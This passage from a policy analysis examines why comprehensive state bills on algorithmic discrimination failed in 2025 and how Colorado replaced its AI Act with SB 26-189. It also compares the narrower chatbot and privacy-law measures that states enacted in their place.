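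Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to the subject of the bills in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*. In their view, the administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programs helps explain why states moved away from laws on algorithmic discrimination. Some opponents did talk this way, and Thierer had warned of a "woke AI train" in the states. In March, Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, replaced a bill that borrowed from Colorado's framework with one that dealt mainly with government use of AI and also covered discrimination against political viewpoints, among other things. This seems the clearest case of a sponsor moving in the administration's direction, although Pluribus News did not report why he changed course.

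The proposed federal moratorium cannot explain the early failures. It would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years, but it did not appear in Congress until May 2025, and the Senate dropped it in July. Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's bill on March 24. By then, Pluribus News reported, the bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont were dead or appeared to be.

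The moratorium proposal could have affected Connecticut's SB 2, which the House was still deciding whether to take up, and the bills that remained pending through the summer. But SB 2 had already faced a veto threat in March. Brennen and colleagues found that in some Democratic states, the moratorium campaign seemed instead to prompt efforts to pass strong AI laws. They cited New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, so these efforts did not necessarily help bills on discrimination.

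### Weak support

Several advocacy groups that were natural allies of Virginia's HB 2094 joined industry in opposing it as written. On February 11, Consumer Reports told a Senate committee that it opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Five days later, EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America took the same position in a letter to all senators. They wanted the bill to cover workers, drop its presumptions in favor of companies, and let consumers sue. They also objected to a clause that let a company refuse an appeal it thought was not in the consumer's "best interest".

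When Youngkin vetoed the bill, an EPIC lawyer said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the group was "pleased to see it vetoed". Maldonado, who had tried to incorporate comments from business and consumer groups, said their positions were often "diametrically opposed".

None of the main bills satisfied both consumer groups and business. Virginia's legislators narrowed their bill, but they lost consumer groups' support and still did not win over the Chamber or the governor. New Mexico's stronger bill kept EPIC's support but did not win the Chamber's, and it failed too.

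The Virginia legislature passed its bill over consumer groups' objections, and Governor Youngkin vetoed it for very different reasons, so it does not follow that the groups killed it. Even with their full support, an override would have needed many Republican votes. Lack of consumer group support probably mattered more where a bill needed advocates to advance, as in Nebraska, where almost nobody testified in favor.

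The bills failed despite public unease about AI. In a May 2024 survey of 2,022 US adults for Consumer Reports, majorities said they were uncomfortable with each use of AI described, such as screening tenants or deciding on loans. But people can dislike these uses without having an opinion about impact assessments, and the survey did not measure how legislators weighed the two.

The spread of state privacy laws is probably the best evidence that business opposition mattered. By March 2025, nineteen states had enacted such laws, most of them following a framework that Virginia first passed in 2021. Consumer advocates criticized that framework as too friendly to industry, much as they criticized HB 2094, but industry had approved it and it spread anyway. Weak consumer support alone had therefore not stopped a similar multistate effort.

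Brennen and colleagues called the failure of every comprehensive algorithmic discrimination bill one of 2025's most surprising developments, given the earlier success of privacy laws. But they also found that no state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025, so the contrast is less sharp for that year. Legislatures in 48 states passed 345 technology laws, 45% more than in 2024, but they preferred narrow ones. Gluck and colleagues saw the same shift and attributed the opposition to broad AI frameworks particularly to industry and free-market advocates, who warned of harm to innovation and competitiveness.

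### Party control

In Virginia, party control explains the outcome well, since the narrow Democratic majority could pass the bill but could not override the Republican governor's veto. CSIS partly blamed the state's "Republican majority", but Democrats controlled both chambers.

Colorado-style bills failed in 2025 even where Republicans could not block them. Pluribus News, using tracking by the government affairs firm MultiState, listed sixteen other states with algorithmic discrimination bills that year. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in nine of them: California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Mexico, New York and Rhode Island. None of the nine enacted a Colorado-style law that year.

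Democratic control was therefore not enough to pass these bills. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto. The bills in New Mexico and Maryland stalled too early for the governor's party to matter. Republican opposition can explain why the model did not spread to Republican states, but in these nine states Democrats either disagreed among themselves or spent their time on other bills.

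Party still had some influence on AI legislation as a whole. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than 75% of the AI bills, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that governors signed, which implies that Republican bills became law roughly twice as often as Democratic ones. The comparison is loose because the parties proposed different kinds of bills. Republican bills often dealt with government use of AI or protected companies from liability, and such bills probably face less resistance from business.

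Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, blamed the failures on short sessions and budget crises and denied that opinion was turning against regulation. He told Pluribus News that bills he considered strong were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York. Time pressure plausibly explains the failure in New Mexico, where the bill was waiting for a floor vote when the session ended, but it is a weak explanation in Massachusetts, where Democrats have had nearly two years to pass H.97.

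## What did states pass instead, and what became of Colorado's own law?

State legislators in 2025 were more willing to regulate AI when a bill dealt with one product or profession. Five of the 20 laws that Gluck and colleagues counted as enacted covered chatbots, a subject on which they found no signed laws in 2024. They link the change to lawsuits and widely reported cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. The main narrow laws were these:

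| State | Law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C | A company that offers an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing the user to crisis services |
| Maine | LD 1727 | A business must tell consumers that a chatbot is not human if they could be misled |
| Utah | HB 452 | A mental health chatbot must identify itself as AI before use, and may promote products in conversation only if it labels them as advertising |
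| California | SB 243 | A companion chatbot company must publish its suicide and self-harm protocol and remind users that the chatbot is not human, every three hours for minors |
| Illinois | HB 1806 | Licensed therapists may use AI only for supplementary support, and nobody may offer AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Nevada | AB 406 | Companies may not offer or advertise AI as mental health care, and licensed providers may use it only for administrative work |
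| Utah | SB 226 | Businesses using generative AI must disclose it only in "high-risk" interactions, such as financial, legal or medical advice |

Utah's SB 226 used Colorado's term "high-risk" for a very different purpose, to narrow a disclosure duty that Utah already had.

None of these laws requires a company to look for bias. An official can check many of their requirements by opening the product and reading the screen. Finding out whether hiring software ranks women lower, by contrast, takes data on many applicants and some agreement on how large a gap is too large. The simpler checks probably made the narrow bills easier to write and defend, apart from any difference in cost.

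At least two of the bills FPF had counted as enacted later failed. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots, and SB 7, on software in employment decisions. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers, limited what employers could use the software for, and let affected workers see the data. Newsom objected that its notice rules would reach even harmless tools. SB 7 failed even though it covered only employment and Newsom's fellow Democrats had passed it.

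After the two vetoes, at most 18 of FPF's 210 bills succeeded. At that rate, the chance that 24 independent bills would all fail is about 12%, compared with 9% using the original count.

### Texas dropped the duty and kept the bill

Representative Capriglione's rewritten bill became law in Texas in June 2025 as HB 149, the Responsible AI Governance Act. The first version included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, borrowed from Colorado's law. The final law instead bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the law, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

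The hiring software that gives low rankings to people with career gaps would almost certainly be lawful under that provision. Neither the vendor nor the employer meant to exclude women, and figures showing that the software excluded them would not prove that they did. An applicant could still sue under ordinary employment law, but HB 149 would not strengthen her case.

Texas's law kept several provisions that protected companies under the Colorado model. Gluck and colleagues describe a presumption of reasonable care for companies that comply, and a defense for those that fix a violation and follow a recognized risk framework. The law also created a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under state supervision, and let the attorney general demand information about a system before filing a case.

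### Privacy law as another route

Some of the Colorado duties advanced in 2025 through privacy law. Senator Maroney's SB 1295 amended Connecticut's privacy act to require impact assessments for certain automated decisions. The bill also lets consumers review such decisions and, for housing decisions, correct the data behind them, according to the supplement by Gluck and colleagues.

California's privacy agency used an existing statute, rather than a new bill, to regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Its regulations require risk assessments, notices and a way to opt out or appeal. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An employer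 whose recruiter actually read the applications would therefore fall outside the rules, much as it would have under Virginia's vetoed bill. The regulations also exempt small companies that do not handle much personal data. If an employer uses a tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works without unlawful discrimination, the employer need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal. It must still meet the notice and access requirements.

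New Jersey's attorney general proposed similar rules in 2025, with an annual risk assessment and disclosure of any tests for bias. Even Republican-led Montana borrowed the phrase "consequential decision" for a law requiring risk policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure. But Gluck and colleagues point out that many of the privacy provisions began before Colorado passed its act. Those provisions suggest that legislators and agencies would accept some of the same duties, but they are weaker evidence that the Colorado bill was spreading.

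### How Colorado replaced its act

Governor Polis had doubts about the Colorado AI Act from the day he signed it. In his letter to legislators, quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*, he called it a "complex compliance regime" and asked for federal rules to prevent a patchwork. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes his objection to the act's central idea of regulating results "regardless of intent". He said discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. That overlooks disparate impact, which employment law already covered, but Texas adopted a similar position a year later.

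Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's lead sponsor, chaired a task force on improving it and introduced SB 318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have delayed the most demanding duties until 2027 and exempted small firms from more of them, raising the cutoff from fewer than 50 workers to fewer than 100. It satisfied neither side, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Bankers said its revised wording on fraud software would bring every card transaction under the law. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, said industry had got 90% of what it wanted but could not agree on the rest.

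On May 5, after the Colorado Technology Association refused to drop its opposition, Rodriguez asked the committee to kill his own bill, and it voted 5–2 to do that. Later that day, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other prominent Democrats asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. Legislators tried to pass a delay the next night but failed, as The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* reported.

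The failures in other states had become an argument against Colorado's act. Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, told the committee that Colorado was still the only state with such a law because bills elsewhere had been shelved or vetoed, and that this threatened the state's competitiveness.

In a special session in August, legislators moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but agreed on no substantive changes, and Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. A bill from Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, to repeal the act died in committee after a 3–2 vote, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025).

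In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on April 27. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser committed not to enforce the act that summer. Both accounts can be right if the state agreed to the order.

Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and it met little opposition. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, whereas the House had passed the 2024 act by only 41–22. Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Its sponsors included Baisley, who had wanted to repeal the 2024 act, and Representative Titone, who had sponsored that act.

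The restraining order came four days before the new bill, so the lawsuit may have hurried legislators. But they also faced the end of the session in mid-May and the act's June 30 start date, and had been trying to revise the act for two years.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and does not repeal the old one any earlier. Read literally, it leaves the original duties in force from June 30, 2026 through the end of the year. This has mattered little in practice because only the attorney general could enforce those duties, and he had said he would not. The xAI case was continuing as of October 8, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), although the law it challenged was due to end in less than three months.

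### What the new Colorado law requires

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps most of the applicant's rights and removes most of the work of looking for discrimination.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Purpose, limits, data, performance and bias tests | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limits and risks, instructions for use and human review |
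| Developer's other duties | Public summary; report discrimination to the state and customers | Tell customers about material updates; keep records for three years |
| Deployer's internal checks | Risk program, impact assessment, annual review for discrimination | None, but keep compliance records for three years |
| Deployer's report of discrimination to the state | Yes | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes, with the system's purpose and a plain description | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
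| Explanation of a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's contribution, data types and sources | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Partial exemption below 50 staff | No exemption by size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation, until 2030 |

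In the hiring example, the vendor would still have to tell the employer that it trained the software on past hiring records. But it must disclose only the risks it knows about, and the law does not require it to test for any, so a vendor that never checked might have no risks to report. The employer no longer has to ask whether the software penalizes career gaps.

The rejected applicant would fare better under the new law. She would learn within 30 days what part the software played, and she could ask for its name, its developer and the sources of her data. She could correct a misread date but not the ranking, because the law excludes predictions and scores from correction. The law also defines human review more strictly. The reviewer must have training and authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the software's output.

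The law's scope remained broad, covering any output that is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking people. A recruiter's involvement therefore does not exempt the software. The law no longer lists legal services among the covered decisions. Hospitals and other organizations under the federal health privacy law are largely exempt except in employment, and lenders can often use the notices federal law already requires.

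The law also requires courts to divide fault between the software vendor and the employer when an applicant sues under existing discrimination law. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or contracted for. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, a change that Holland & Knight (2026) said required immediate review of AI contracts. Colorado largely relied on existing discrimination law, as critics of the 2025 bills had asked states to do, but made it clearer that vendors can also be liable.

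Legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of a staff position. Virginia's analysts had expected HB 2094 to require at least three people.

### The fight over the rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. A draft of the rules from October 6, 2026 showed that replacing the act had not settled the dispute over how much influence software must have on a decision before the law applies. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) details the US Chamber of Commerce's objections.

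Under the draft, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and it was consistent with the result. A recruiter who saw a low ranking and rejected the applicant would trigger the presumption. The employer could rebut it, for example with evidence that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber said this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter and accurate software will often agree. That is a fair point, but the employer holds nearly all the evidence of how it made the decision, so without some presumption the attorney general would find it very hard to prove influence.

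The Chamber also objected to several disclosures. The draft would require employers to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker or school, and would presume that employers know where their vendors got it. Applicants could see their final rank or score, which the Chamber said might let people work out how a proprietary model operates. If other companies held the relevant data, the employer would have 15 days to give the applicant a list of all of them.

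Weiser's department said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules and a study of their cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also asked for changes and raised concerns about the short time to comply.

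EPIC and two other advocacy groups called the draft a positive step but wanted it stronger. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams, who had supported New Mexico's bill in 2025, testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. So business and consumer groups still wanted opposite things from a law with far fewer duties than the one it replaced.

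### Did 2026 change the picture?

Connecticut, where Governor Lamont had threatened to veto SB 2 in 2025, enacted an AI law, the CART Act, in 2026. Mills reports that its first duties began on October 1. One requires employers to disclose whether AI was involved when they give federally required notice of mass layoffs. This provision resembles what other states had been willing to pass because it requires disclosure rather than a search for bias.

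Virginia may be the clearest test of the party explanation, because Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Governor Youngkin in January 2026, so a revived HB 2094 would no longer have faced his veto. Zweifel-Keegan's November 2026 guide to the coming rules on automated decisions discusses only California and Colorado. This is weak evidence that Virginia had not enacted a successor to the bill, but it doesn't show whether a legislator introduced one.

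Colorado provides better evidence for the view that business opposition and Democratic doubts about the model mattered more than party control, at least in states that Democrats ran. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship throughout, so Republicans could not have forced them to drop the duty of care or the impact assessments. Democrats dropped both anyway, and the bill then passed almost unanimously.

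Federal pressure grew after the Senate dropped the moratorium in July 2025, but Congress did not revive it that year. Republican leaders tried in December to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law in particular and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the administration issued another proposal aimed at state AI laws. Like the order, it singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already voted to repeal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

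These efforts had not displaced state regulation by late November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan still expected both the Colorado law and the California rules to take effect on January 1. They may have made Colorado's legislators more willing to compromise. But Polis had already asked for major changes in May 2024, under President Biden, and Rodriguez had offered many of them a year before xAI sued.
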